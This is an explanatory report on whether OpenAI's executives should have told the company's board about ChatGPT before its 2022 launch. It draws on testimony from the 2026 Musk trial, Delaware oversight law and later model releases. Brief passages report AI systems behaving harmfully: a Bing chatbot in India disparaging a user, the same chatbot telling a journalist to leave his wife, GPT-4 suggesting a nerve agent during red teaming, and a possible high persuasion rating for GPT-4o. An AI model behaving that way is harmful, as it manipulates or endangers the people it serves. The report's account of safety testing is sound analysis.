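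None of this contradicts what Toner said about ChatGPT. Taylor's list covers what OpenAI told investors, customers and partners, but not what Altman told the directors, which was Toner's whole complaint. The employees' support for Altman shows they wanted him as chief executive, but most of them would have had no way of knowing what he had told the board in November 2022.

The review's conclusion and McCauley's list of incidents can both be right, even though half of the incidents involved safety reviews. The directors may have objected mainly to being misled about those reviews, without thinking the products themselves were dangerous. Similarly, a director could consider ChatGPT harmless and still object to learning about it online.

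Taylor was not on the board when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so he had no first-hand knowledge of whether it was told in advance. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him as a director before being dismissed. She recalled that Taylor may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Taylor's statement is good evidence of the position OpenAI wanted to take in 2024, but it provides little evidence about the launch. Zilis complained at the trial that the firm OpenAI had hired to investigate had not told the public what really happened. Without the firm's detailed findings, outsiders can't tell whether it asked anyone about ChatGPT.

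Neither Bloomberg's article nor Hetzner's in Fortune quoted a reply from Altman to Toner's podcast. OpenAI did not immediately comment to Bloomberg and did not respond to Fortune. Altman has often discussed his dismissal since then, so he may have disputed her account of the launch elsewhere.

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, six days after the jury heard from Toner and Zilis. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed him on the former directors' accusations, he acknowledged "a breakdown of trust between me and the board" and a big difference of opinion.

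Altman also doubted that a lack of candour, the reason the directors gave for dismissing him, was the full reason, and he pointed out that they had asked him to return the next morning, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). He called himself honest and trustworthy but admitted telling the occasional lie.

Taylor disputed why Altman had been dismissed, and Altman denied that he had meant to deceive anyone, but neither man said in these answers that OpenAI had told the non-employee directors about ChatGPT. Altman was probably describing his relations with the board as a whole when he spoke of "misunderstandings", so the word should not be taken as his explanation for this one event. It fits the launch particularly poorly because Toner's complaint was that she had heard nothing.

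Neither KTVU nor Daily Journal reports that Molo asked Altman directly whether he had told the board. Lawyers often avoid a question when they already have the evidence they want and the witness might use his answer to explain it away. If that was Molo's reason, his tactics may have kept the public from hearing Altman's sworn account of what he told the directors.

### How the trial ended

On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the legal deadline, which was two or three years depending on the claim. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, according to KTVU.

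The case failed because of a deadline, so the court did not rule on whether anyone had told the board about ChatGPT. Nor did it need to decide whether Toner, McCauley and Zilis were truthful, or whether Altman was. Before the trial, the judge had said that part of the dispute was about whether a jury would find the witnesses credible. Neither side can fairly claim that the verdict settled who was telling the truth.

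A verdict for Musk might not have settled the matter either. He was suing for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so he had to show that OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity's assets or unfairly profited from them. A jury could have decided that either way without considering who knew about ChatGPT before its launch. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's lawyers, testified that it was unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information. But Schizer had not witnessed the events himself and was assuming that Molo's version of them was true.

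Musk said he would appeal. An appeal would presumably concern the deadline, so it is unlikely to produce a finding on whether the board was told. Minutes of the meeting that Zilis described, if anyone took them, or testimony from D'Angelo, Hoffman or Hurd would be more likely to settle the question.

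## Should the board have been told?

The trial ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI's executives did anything wrong by not telling the six non-employee directors about ChatGPT. The executives probably broke no rule a court would have enforced. But they should have told the directors, because OpenAI had been selling tools to developers and was about to offer a free chatbot to everybody, and a short email would have been enough. The case that they should also have asked for the board's permission is much weaker.

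### The exchange in The Economist

In The Economist on 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley stood by their decision to dismiss Altman, arguing that the directors had to oversee the company independently and keep it to its public mission. They accused him of fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. Their larger argument about regulation, as Business Insider summarised it, was that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves, so outsiders must hold them accountable.

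Toner's podcast interview, in which she complained about ChatGPT, came out two days later. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had joined the board together after Altman's dismissal. They replied to her in The Economist on 30 May. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "as a research project to learn more about how useful its models are", according to Business Insider, and that GPT-3.5 had already been available for more than eight months. The Decoder reports that they also argued that nobody could have foreseen ChatGPT's commercial success.

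The argument here is that the omission was unimportant, not that the directors were told. That position is easier to defend, especially now that three former directors have testified.

Taylor and Summers also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact (Reuters, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, 2024). Those six months began just after a board had dismissed him for a lack of candour, when he had good reason to be careful, so they are little evidence of how forthcoming he was in 2022. The two directors also cited WilmerHale's review, in which the firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents.

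Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, thought that the review's finding about safety addressed a claim nobody had made. He pointed out in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the old board had complained about candour, and that OpenAI's own summary of the review mentioned a "breakdown in trust". He is right about that, but Taylor and Summers's remarks about GPT-3.5 and the research project are relevant to what the directors should have heard, and they deserve a proper answer.

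### GPT-3.5 was already available

Boards leave most product decisions to managers. Directors who work about three hours a week can't follow every new feature, and a company that consulted them about each one would move very slowly. If developers had been using GPT-3.5 since March 2022, a chat page for much the same model could look like one more feature.

This argument depends on the model mattering much more than the audience. Marcus objected that the API was a "backend tool" for programmers, whereas ChatGPT was a consumer product that could give a false impression of being human. He thought the board "should have been apprised that this was in the works". He somewhat overstates the contrast, because OpenAI's customers could already type requests to its models in the Playground. But hardly anyone outside the industry did, and OpenAI built ChatGPT to reach people outside it.

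The argument is also incomplete, because GPT-3.5's availability to developers does not show that anyone had told the directors about it, or that they had discussed what might happen if the public got access. If they had considered those risks in March, there would have been less reason to write to them again in November. Taylor and Summers did not claim that the directors had considered them, at least in the passages that the press quoted.

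Altman's own practice is harder to reconcile with the argument that familiar technology makes a release too minor to mention to the board. In October 2022 he emailed the board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3, which was then more than two years old. He had a better reason to write about that model, because it would have run on people's own computers and OpenAI could never have taken it back, whereas it could have switched off ChatGPT in minutes. But Altman also told the directors that he wanted to move before a competitor did, and he had the same motive for launching ChatGPT a few weeks later.

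### Nobody expected a large launch

Staff mostly guessed that ChatGPT would have tens of thousands of users. When Toner's remarks circulated online in 2024, one reader suggested that a "low-key research preview" with such modest prospects may not have been important enough at the time to report to the board. This is the best defence of the executives because it is based on what they knew then.

Another reader replied that it depends on what the board normally discussed. Failing to mention ChatGPT would be striking if the directors debated decisions as small as buying an office coffee machine, but much less so if they met once a year to check that OpenAI was solvent. It would look worse if a director had asked for more information about products and still heard nothing.

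OpenAI's board was much closer to the first case. The directors had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 that summer and had received Altman's October email, so they were hearing about unreleased models and planned releases as well as the accounts. It is not known whether any of them had asked about upcoming products.

The launch could also have been important in ways the low forecasts didn't measure. By Lightcap's account, the executives had spent an entire meeting on whether a company that served developers and businesses should release a chatbot to the public. It is hard to argue that a question they discussed at such length didn't merit an email to the board. In most companies, directors would expect to hear about a move into a new market even if the first product was small.

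OpenAI did not limit the number of ChatGPT users, so its executives were relying on a guess about public demand when they treated the release as too small to report. A cap of 50,000 accounts would have kept the release small whatever the demand. OpenAI's defenders could then have argued more convincingly that the launch was an experiment of the kind young companies run all the time.

### A board set up to check the company

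Toner responds to comparisons with other companies by saying that OpenAI's "was not a normal board". Neowin (2024) quotes her as saying that the board's explicit purpose was to make sure that the company's public-good mission came before profits and investors' interests. McCauley testified that she had joined a nonprofit "structured to resist pressure from investors". Piedmont Exedra reports that this structure depended on the leadership keeping the board informed.

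The way OpenAI chose its launch date makes this more than a general point. Its charter warned against a race in which developers had no time for precautions, and Altman reportedly hurried the launch because of a rumour about Anthropic. The executives were under competitive pressure, so they were badly placed to judge alone whether that pressure was distorting their decision. Non-employee directors could have given a second opinion. (The hurry did not clearly break the charter, but it was a small example of the behaviour that had worried OpenAI when it wrote the document.)

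Musk's lawyers called David Schizer as a governance expert. He is a former dean of Columbia Law School and spent three years running a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees. Schizer told the jury that directors owe a nonprofit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. He said they oversee the people who manage it rather than managing it themselves, and that one of their most important tasks is to choose the chief executive, judge his work and dismiss him if he isn't advancing the mission.

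Either side could use that description. If directors don't manage, they shouldn't be approving every product. But they can't evaluate a chief executive without knowing what he is doing, which helps explain why Schizer objected to Altman keeping the board poorly informed.

Piedmont Exedra reports that one of the facts Molo asked Schizer to assume was about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Molo said Altman had released it without a safety review after falsely telling others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This alleged false statement is a more serious accusation than the complaint about ChatGPT, which is that Altman said nothing. Schizer's general principle covers both, but his strongest words were about GPT-4 Turbo.

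Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had received between $300,000 and $375,000. Under cross-examination, Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, suggested that Schizer was unqualified because he knew nothing about AI. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about AI to assess a nonprofit board's responsibilities. That is a fair answer on whether a board needs reliable information. It is less persuasive on whether one chatbot was important enough to report to the board, since that depends partly on how the chatbot differed from earlier products.

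OpenAI called its own experts in reply. Local News Matters reported that one of them, Harvard law professor John Coates, said Schizer's testimony was repeatedly in error or flatly wrong. The criticisms it reported concern whether the nonprofit got a fair deal in its transactions with the company and Microsoft, not what a chief executive should tell his board.

Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, testified that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, and that in most of the cases he examined the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit had. He was defending OpenAI's structure, but his evidence also helps the former directors, because a board with unusually strong control can make more use of information.

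### Telling the board and asking its approval

Telling the board would have left the decision with Altman. The directors could have asked questions, given advice or, if alarmed enough, called a meeting and stopped the launch. If OpenAI had needed their approval, it could not have launched until a majority agreed, and a busy or undecided board could have delayed the launch without objecting to it.

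The former directors' reported complaints are about not being kept informed. In The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, for instance, Zilis objects to the lack of communication with the board but doesn't say the directors should have voted on the release.

A board vote on the launch would have been hard to justify. The team had two weeks, most non-employee directors had other jobs, and the model was barely stronger than the one developers were already using. Approving a product also makes directors partly responsible for it, so they might have been slower to criticise ChatGPT afterwards. A vote is easier to justify when a release can't be reversed or involves a model with clearly dangerous abilities.

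Notifying the board would have been easy by comparison, since three of the nine directors already knew and only six remained to be told. The main drawback was the risk of a leak, because Hoffman had co-founded a rival company and Zilis was close to Musk. Altman could have reduced that risk by leaving out technical details, or by telling directors with a conflict only shortly before the launch. A leak would have been embarrassing, but OpenAI was about to announce the chatbot publicly anyway.

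The timing of the notice would also have mattered. An email on 29 November would have spared Toner from learning about ChatGPT on Twitter, but it would have left no time for useful questions. An email in mid-November would have given the directors two weeks to ask who would deal with abusive users if more people came than expected, how reliable the rumour about Anthropic was, and why OpenAI wasn't capping the number of accounts.

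Telling the board probably wouldn't have stopped the launch. Altman wanted it, the chatbot seemed like a modest product, and the directors kept him for another year after they found out. But a director's question about abuse could have been useful, because OpenAI had prepared least for that problem. If the directors had said nothing, they would still have shared responsibility for the decision and could not have objected later that they weren't told.

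### What Delaware law required

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware's corporation statute, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors can hire officers, leave daily decisions to them and rely in good faith on what they report. The statute does not require a board vote to launch a product. Altman could therefore lawfully launch ChatGPT without asking the board, unless OpenAI's bylaws or a board resolution required a vote. No such rule seems to be public.

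Directors who delegate decisions must still pay attention. The leading case is *Caremark*, from 1996, which concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after federal investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented the wrongdoing. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system that brings them the information they need, but that they could be held personally liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that directors breach this duty only if they act in bad faith, either by making no attempt to set up a reporting system or by consciously ignoring the one they have.

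In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court considered a board accused of making no attempt to set up a reporting system. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream, and three people died after eating products contaminated with the bacterium listeria. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but according to the lawsuit, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must pass such warnings on. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company like this and allowed the suit to proceed. Blue Bell's chief executive also chaired the board, so one director did know about the problem, but that did not amount to a reporting system for the board as a whole. The same reasoning suggests that OpenAI's board was not necessarily informed about ChatGPT just because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever sat on it.

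A lawsuit over ChatGPT would probably have failed, even though the release of AI systems to the public is surely critical to a charity whose purpose is to make AI benefit humanity, just as food safety is critical to an ice cream maker. Oversight cases are mainly about illegal conduct and companies that break safety regulations, and in 2022 hardly any American law regulated the release of a chatbot. Delaware judges have been reluctant to extend the duty to ordinary business risks. In 2009, for example, one dismissed the main oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages. OpenAI's board also received some information, including the GPT-4 demonstration, so it would be hard to show that it had no reporting system at all.

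The directors also have a duty under *Caremark*, and a plaintiff relying on it would ask why Toner, McCauley and their colleagues had not insisted on hearing about releases. Toner has a partial defence, since she says that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes, and directors can rely in good faith on what officers tell them. But inaccurate information about safety processes doesn't explain why the board had no rule about launches.

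Altman had his own duties as an officer. In January 2023, two months after the launch, a Delaware judge held in a case about McDonald's that officers must also exercise oversight within their areas, including by reporting serious warning signs to their superiors. In that case, an executive was accused of ignoring sexual harassment. A planned chatbot that had passed the company's own tests is a much weaker warning sign, so the ruling would not clearly have required Altman to write to the board either.

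How this applies to a nonprofit is less certain. Delaware's corporation statute covers nonprofits with some adjustments, and in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) the state's Supreme Court judged the directors of a charitable foundation largely by the standards for company directors, not the stricter ones for trustees. It also recognised that they have a special duty to advance the charity's purposes, which would give a court some reason to treat the mission as part of what OpenAI's directors had to monitor. ChatGPT complicates this further because it came from the company beneath the nonprofit, and Delaware lets partnerships change many of these duties by contract.

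The bigger difference is who can sue the directors. Shareholders brought the *Caremark* and *Marchand* cases, but a charity has no shareholders. The state attorney general is normally the one who can sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose. Attorneys general have many charities to supervise and limited staff, so they were unlikely to pursue a missed email about a free chatbot.

The law is a poor guide to what Altman should have done. Judges set a low minimum standard because they don't want to punish directors for every mistake, and a chief executive can meet it while leaving his board badly informed. A written rule from the board would have been far more useful.

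### Three possible reporting rules

The comparison below is illustrative, as OpenAI is not known to have had any of these rules in 2022. Each would have required executives to tell the directors about a release in advance, but not to ask for their approval.

| Executives must report | What OpenAI knew in mid-November 2022 | Would they have had to report ChatGPT? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any release they expect to exceed one million users | Most staff guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000; the highest bet for the first week was 100,000 | No |
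| Any model above a set level of capability | ChatGPT scored about the same as existing models on standard benchmarks | Probably not, though it depends on the level and the wording |
| Any first release of a product to the general public | ChatGPT would be free to anyone who opened an account | Yes |

The guesses about user numbers may date from slightly after the middle of the month, but there is no evidence that people expected more users when Altman made the decision.

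**Expected users.** This rule fails because it depends on the forecast that turned out to be wrong. Accounting for uncertainty wouldn't have helped much. An executive who saw a 95% chance of 50,000 users and a 5% chance of two million would have expected 147,500 on average, still far below a million. A better rule would require a report if there was at least a 5% chance of a million users. That might have worked, but only if somebody had been willing to put 5% in writing when colleagues thought a million was wildly optimistic.

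If the board had set the capability level for reporting just above the models that developers could already use, ChatGPT would have fallen below it. If it had set the level lower, executives would have had to report GPT-3.5 when developers got it in March. They would have had to report again in November only if the rule covered every release, not just every new model. GPT-4 would have qualified at either level. This is close to what happened, since the directors saw GPT-4 in the summer but heard nothing about the weaker product that came out first. Perhaps the executives were informally following a rule like this, and thought of the board as a place to discuss powerful models.

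If the rule had been to tell the board about any first public release, the executives would have needed no forecast or benchmark to apply it, because they had chosen who would be able to use ChatGPT. The board would still have had to word the rule carefully, since somebody could have argued that the Playground had already made GPT-3.5 public. It would have been safer for the rule to cover any new product meant for people who are not developers.

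The third rule deserves some suspicion because it is easy to design a rule that catches a case whose outcome is already known. It would have produced some unnecessary emails about products that nobody remembers, but OpenAI opened few new products to the public in 2022, and the directors could have read each email in a few minutes. A more serious weakness is that once ChatGPT was public, OpenAI could have put a much stronger model behind the same web page without triggering the rule, since this would not have been a first release. A board that wanted to hear about both ChatGPT and GPT-4 would also have needed the capability rule.

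## Were OpenAI's other releases decided in the same way?

OpenAI had no known rule in 2022 about telling its directors about releases, but it did have a process for reviewing some models before release. It spent about seven months preparing GPT-4, a stronger model it had already trained when it launched ChatGPT. Two releases in 2024 were more like ChatGPT's. Insiders say that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in nine days to get ahead of a Google event, and that Altman pushed through the release of another model, o1, while many staff thought it wasn't ready. Former directors and executives have accused Altman of misreporting what the reviewers had approved.

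OpenAI had once been much slower to release its models. In 2019 it said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, and it published the model in stages over about nine months. According to The Decoder, two students matched GPT-2's performance within a few months, and the warning mainly brought OpenAI a lot of attention. OpenAI had little to lose by waiting, since it had no products to sell at the time.

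### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was a review panel that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, separate from the nonprofit's board of directors. The fullest public description of it is in Microsoft (2023), which the company wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit and issued on 26 October 2023, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*. Microsoft said that the two companies set up the panel's processes in 2021, well before any law required them.

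The companies agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Staff then documented in detail how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, and included results from adversarial testing and outside evaluators where appropriate. The panel also looked for abilities that nobody had known the model had. Microsoft separately checked the finished product, because a product can have filters and other safeguards that the model alone lacks.

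Microsoft did not say in this description who sat on the panel or whether either company could block a release alone. No list of members seems to be public. The joint panel presumably included employees of both companies, but outsiders can't tell how many of them answered to Altman or worked on the products they reviewed.

There seems to be no public record of the panel reviewing ChatGPT. Microsoft wrote that the panel had reviewed several advanced models, but named only GPT-4. The rules may well not have required a review of ChatGPT, because whether a model needed review depended on its capability, and ChatGPT scored about the same as models that developers could already use. "Downstream deployment" could mean putting an existing model into a new product, which would describe ChatGPT, but the rule would still have applied only if GPT-3.5 was above the threshold. The companies do not appear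 to have published the thresholds.

It is also possible that OpenAI skipped a review that ChatGPT needed. That seems less likely, because the former directors have complained about other missed reviews, but none is reported to have made the same complaint about ChatGPT.

### Three GPT-4 enhancements

In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, but does not explain what the enhancements were or whether OpenAI released the other two without approval.

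GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, so "winter 2022" probably means the end of that year. If so, Altman was telling the directors about safety approvals for GPT-4 at around the time he launched ChatGPT, so he had a chance to tell them about the launch but didn't.

Toner's podcast complaint about safety processes was broader. She said Altman had misinformed the directors "on multiple occasions", which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes were working, according to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. A false assurance can hinder oversight more than silence does, because directors who are told that reviewers have approved a release have no reason to ask about it.

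As Transformer pointed out, Bret Taylor's reply did not address Toner's specific claims. The WilmerHale review he cited concluded that nothing Altman had done required his removal, according to *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). That conclusion is about how serious his conduct was and leaves open whether he misreported the approvals. The closest Altman has come to answering the claims is his general testimony that he was not trying to deceive the board. He could have made an honest mistake, such as assuming that approvals he expected had already come through.

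### The test in India

Microsoft tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine on users in India in 2022, months before the public launch. One user reported on a Microsoft forum that it had called her "irrelevant and doomed", and another wrote that Microsoft should remove it or fix it completely, according to Semafor. A customer service representative on the forum, who seemed not to know about the public trial, asked whether the complaint had anything to do with Bing.

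Futurism dates the test to shortly after ChatGPT's release. That is probably slightly too late, because Futurism also reports that users were complaining by late November, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Fortune (2023) also reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months before its strange behaviour became front-page news.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the panel had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Hagey reports the same thing. The timing fits, because Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Chambers, a technology journalist, that Microsoft received "an exciting new model from OpenAI" in summer 2022 and began thinking about how to combine it safely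 with web search. The forum posts alone don't show which model wrote the chatbot's replies. If it was GPT-4, some of the public were using a stronger model than ChatGPT's before ChatGPT launched.

A Microsoft spokesperson seemed to confirm the early testing to Futurism, but that does not show whether the panel had approved it. Microsoft later said that the panel had reviewed GPT-4, but the review could have come after the test. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected because she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents" while its technology was still fairly weak. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company took a better approach to safety than Musk's AI company, xAI. That may have helped OpenAI against Musk, but it does not address her objection to the test in India.

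Altman did not tell the directors about the test. *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (TBPN Digest, 2025) reports that they sat through a six-hour meeting without hearing about it, and that one of them then learned of it in the hallway. Business Today (2025) also reports that the independent directors found out informally. Both accounts appear to depend on Hagey, so they add little to her reporting. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the test at the time. If he didn't, the episode mostly shows that OpenAI had little control over what its partner did with its models.

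The hallway story resembles Business Insider's account of the employee who asked a director about ChatGPT. Employees may have had to approach a director on two occasions, but a reporter, or Toner herself, could also have merged the two episodes. That would explain why other accounts of her testimony mention only the screenshots on Twitter.

### What Murati said about the lawyers

Mira Murati's accusation concerns a later model. In a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No," according to TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), a copy of a report by The Verge. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies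 About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, which credits The New Yorker for that detail. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, less than two weeks before the directors dismissed Altman.

Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026). She is therefore a first-hand witness to what each man told her, but a message or memo from Kwon would be better evidence of what the lawyers had advised than her memory.

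Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, treats the answer as an admission that Altman told a falsehood. The statement may well have been an honest mistake. GPT-4 Turbo was a new version of a model that the panel had reviewed, so someone in the legal department could have said that it needed less scrutiny, and Altman could have taken that to mean it needed none.

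Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of why they were dismissing him, according to Khaleej Times. She described her criticism of him as "completely management related" and said he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, a complaint that fits her account of the legal advice.

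Altman's reported denial at the trial concerned the board, not what he told Murati. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo ever went through a review. Molo told Schizer that it had not, but this was only an assumption.

### Seven months with GPT-4

OpenAI took far more care over GPT-4 than over ChatGPT. Microsoft received GPT-4 in summer 2022 and "straightaway" assembled a group of testers to probe it in its raw state, Crampton said. OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts, who spent six months trying to break the model, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and other sources of information and got it to suggest a new nerve agent.

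Experts in chemical, biological and nuclear risks could use early versions of GPT-4. After ChatGPT's release, by contrast, researchers in various fields posted about their own informal experiments, and most had only the public version with its safeguards in place, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). Testers can learn more from a model without safeguards, because they can see what someone might get out of it if the safeguards fail.

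OpenAI published some of what the experts found. Without safeguards, GPT-4 gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than earlier models had. It could help someone try to identify private individuals when combined with outside data. It could also make parts of a cyberattack easier, such as tricking people into giving up information, though it was not vastly better than earlier models at hacking. OpenAI had published no comparable findings when it released ChatGPT.

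No agreed standard existed for this kind of testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* compared OpenAI's work with a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute released the framework in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out, so OpenAI had to design most of its tests without it.

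OpenAI also could not take as long as it liked. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were applying "very, very high pressure" to get OpenAI's models to consumers quickly. A manager cited this pressure in refusing to reconsider a reorganisation of Microsoft's AI ethics team.

The public also used GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it in March 2023, because Microsoft had already built it into the new Bing. Microsoft said it had put the chatbot through many rounds of red teaming before that limited launch, with some testers acting like ordinary, well-meaning users. Despite months of testing and a formal review, the chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. Users in India had already reported similar behaviour the previous autumn.

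Still, the same executives prepared GPT-4 and ChatGPT during the same months but treated them very differently. That fits the Deployment Safety Board's thresholds, which depended on what a model could do rather than how many people would use it.

### GPT-4o and Google's event

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could respond to speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to open its annual developer conference. According to sources who spoke to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI's staff knew that Google planned to announce new AI features there, and the company scheduled its own event to draw attention away from them. Safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed releases for them before, but this time she said the date could not change.

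Other reports put the testing at a week or less, though the difference between seven days and nine may only reflect what each source counted as testing. OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. This matters more than the exact length of the testing, because it suggests that OpenAI expected to launch regardless of the results. An OpenAI spokesman conceded that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

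The tests were not entirely finished by launch day, though the preliminary verdict was that GPT-4o was safe. One source told Kahn and colleagues that a safety researcher later found the model might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, its ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had rated it "medium", and rules it had adopted a few months earlier barred it from releasing a model rated "high". OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw, that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process", and that only its own readiness determined its launch dates. It also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

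OpenAI could be right about the rating, but the report doesn't give the scores an outsider would need to check it. OpenAI's claim about the date is harder to believe, because several sources describe a deadline that safety staff could not move, and the launch came one day before Google's event. Large-scale use is also poor evidence about persuasion, since people who have been talked into a false belief usually don't know it.

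Nine days is less than the two weeks OpenAI spent testing ChatGPT, and about a twentieth of the time the outside experts had with GPT-4. But OpenAI was better prepared by then, with tests left over from GPT-4 and a Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI (2025) says the group is drawn from several departments, assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, cite an OpenAI statement of 21 May 2024, eight days after GPT-4o's launch, that the group reviewed reports on models' capabilities before deployment. The group presumably reviewed GPT-4o, though perhaps with incomplete test results.

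### Altman and o1

The closest parallel to the ChatGPT decision may be o1, a model for step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted to release it almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it, largely to show potential investors that the company was still ahead. Many of Murati's teams thought it was not ready, and some staff thought it was not safe enough. They were overruled, as some staff had been before ChatGPT. OpenAI called the first public version a "preview", and the team that refines models after training was still working on it weeks later.

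OpenAI responded with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two directors on the board's new safety committee, who said that the release showed "rigorous evaluations" and that the company had delivered o1 safely. Their support carries some weight because Kolter is a computer scientist and neither man worked for OpenAI. But o1 could have been safe and still have come out earlier than the people building it wanted. The account of Altman's motive, however, comes mainly from one anonymous source, who spoke shortly after Murati announced her departure.

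### A pattern, or the cases that came out?

| Release or test | Time from decision to release | Tests | Review body | Notice to directors | Outside pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | About two weeks | Red teaming for much of that time | No known review | Six non-employee directors not told | Rumour about Anthropic |
| India test, late 2022 | Not known | Microsoft had been testing a new OpenAI model since summer | Reportedly no approval beforehand | Reportedly not told | Not known |
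| GPT-4 enhancements, winter 2022 | Not known | Not known | Deployment Safety Board reportedly approved one of three | Reportedly told that it had approved all three | Not known |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Not known; about seven months after training | About 50 outside experts over six months | Deployment Safety Board | Saw a demonstration in summer 2022 | Microsoft wanted to move quickly |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Not known | Not known | Not known; Murati disputes that lawyers had excused it | Not known | Not known |
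| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Not known | Nine days or less | Presumably the Safety Advisory Group | Not known | Google's event |
| o1, September 2024 | Not known; reportedly rushed after training | Not known; refinement continued after release | Not known | Not known | Investors |

ChatGPT is the only release here with a reasonably firm decision date, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether two weeks from decision to launch was unusually short.

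The cases are also a biased sample. Former directors described the enhancements and the India test when explaining why they had dismissed Altman. Musk's lawyers presented Murati's answer to a jury because it hurt Altman, and unhappy employees told reporters about GPT-4o and o1. People have little reason to leak a review that went smoothly. Microsoft says that the Deployment Safety Board reviewed several models, and Murati sometimes won her safety teams a delay, but there are hardly any details of those occasions. The total number of reviews is not public, and three disputed reviews would be alarming out of four but much less so out of 40. Some failures may also be missing, since the people who spoke to Kahn and colleagues feared breaching their confidentiality agreements.

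Insiders' accounts suggest a pattern in the timing of OpenAI's releases. They describe the company's leaders hurrying the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and o1 because of rivals or investors, while some staff wanted to wait. The accounts cover almost two years and come partly from different people, but they don't show that most releases went this way.

There is less evidence that Altman habitually kept information about releases from the directors. The three known examples all date from around the end of 2022 and come largely from the same few directors, although Campbell supports the claim that the India test went ahead without approval. Almost nothing is known about what directors heard before the 2024 launches.

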